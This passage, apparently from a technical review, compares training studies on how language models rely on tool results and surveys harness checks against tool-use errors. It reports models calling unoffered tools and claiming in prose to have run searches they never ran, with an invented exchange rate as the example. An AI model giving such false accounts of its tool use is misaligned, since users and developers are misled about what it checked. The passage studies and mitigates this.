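These results seem to contradict Yin and colleagues, who used DPO against invented tool use and report that it meaningfully reduced the problem but made the model substantially less useful. They call this trade-off fundamental and say that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". Relign reduced hallucination and improved utility. This is partly because the studies measured usefulness differently. On most of Xu and colleagues' tasks a reliable model should hold back, so caution raises its score, while Yin and colleagues used tasks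 that tools could solve. Relign's training also included 4,000 ordinary tasks, which kept the model practiced at calling tools when it should. The trade-off is a serious risk, but calling it unavoidable is too strong.

Varlamov and colleagues saw both outcomes when they trained four models the same way, to keep their own answer if the tool was wrong and follow the tool if it was right. After training on example answers, Gemma 2 9B kept correct memories 17.0 points more often and followed correct results 5.6 points more often. Llama 3.1 8B gained 14.3 points with no clear loss. Qwen2.5-7B followed both correct and incorrect results more often. Mistral 7B came to rely less on tools in general. It kept correct memories 41.8 points more often, but it followed correct results 27.6 points less often and declined to answer after a tool error 57.7 points less often. DPO produced smaller changes and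 succeeded with the same two models, Gemma and Llama.

In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, the trained model declined less often after an error. This may be because every training example contained a correct or an incorrect result and ended with an answer, so the model never practised declining. Yin and colleagues' tool training also lacked examples of declining. Developers can guard against this by fine-tuning on requests with no tool, a broken tool and a working tool, then testing the model on all three.

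### Checks in the harness

A harness can enforce some rules whatever the model writes. The simplest is a *registry check*, in which the harness checks, before running a call, that the named tool is on the list it offered for that request. If it checks against everything the software could run instead, a withheld function will still run when the model calls it, as Czapla found at Answer.AI.

When a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the harness can stop or re-prompt. Re-prompting means telling the model that no tool called `web_search` exists, listing the tools that do, and giving it another turn. This adds a round and needs a limit, since a model with a strong habit of calling the tool may do so again. The message should also include instructions for when none of the tools fits, and it should be worded carefully because an error message can lead a model to fall back on outdated memory.

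*Constrained output* prevents the wrong name from appearing at all. As the model writes a call, the harness sets the probability of every disallowed continuation to zero and rescales the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u),

where the sum runs over the allowed tools u. Suppose a model that has lost its search tool would write `web_search` with a probability of 90%, `get_weather` with 8% and `get_time` with 2%. If only the last two are on the list, they now have 80% and 20%. The model will call one of them, and neither can return an exchange rate. The constraint has turned a call to an unoffered tool into a call to an unsuitable one, which is harder for the harness to spot. The allowed choices should therefore include making no call.

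Constraints on a model's output are very good at fixing the form of its tool calls. When Varlamov and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B freely choose whether and how to call a tool, it followed the expected procedure in only 32.8% of 324 tests, mostly because its arguments didn't match the tool's specification. Forcing the output to fit the specification raised this to 99.2%, while training the same model on preferences raised it only to 36.0%. Qwen2.5-7B did equally well with either method. A correctly formed call can still return a wrong answer, and the constraint did not help the model decide whether to believe it.

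A developer can also offer tools under the names and in the format that the model learned in training. gpt-oss stopped making failed calls to `apply_patch` once Mavrin supplied that tool. This removes the conflict, but only if the developer is willing to provide the tool. A developer who is withholding a tool on purpose could still list it under its familiar name and have it return a clear refusal. The call would then be valid and the harness could answer it safely, but the model would use a turn on it.

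Another remedy is for the software around a tool to check each result and change its status from "ok" to "error" when the value is unusable. Sethi and colleagues suggest this because Gemini 2.5 Flash honestly reported failures marked "error", but they haven't tested it. A program can easily recognize `[REDACTED]` or a missing field, but it can tell that a balance is from last month only if the result includes a date. An empty list is also hard to classify, because it may correctly show that nothing matched.

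These measures differ in which of the three main errors they catch:

| Measure | Call to an unoffered tool | Invented result in prose | Old answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry check | Blocks it | No | No |
| Re-prompting | Gives the model a second chance | No | Can cause one |
| Constrained output | Prevents it, may cause an unsuitable call | No | No |
| Familiar tool names | Prevents it if the tool exists | Not directly | Only if the tool fetches newer facts |
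| Marking bad results as errors | No | Reduces it after a failed call | Can cause one |

The middle column is mostly empty because a reply such as "I've just checked, and one euro buys 176.40 yen" contains no tool call to inspect. To catch it, a harness has to compare the reply with its own log. To recognize that a reply claims a search, the harness needs either a list of phrases, which will miss new wording, or a second language model, which adds cost and makes its own mistakes.

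Even that comparison misses an old exchange rate if the reply doesn't mention a search. For a narrow product, the harness could hold back any rate that doesn't match one in a tool result from the same conversation. This would catch both the invented 176.40 and the remembered 170. It would also hold back a rate the customer typed in and wanted the assistant to use, unless the developer made an exception.
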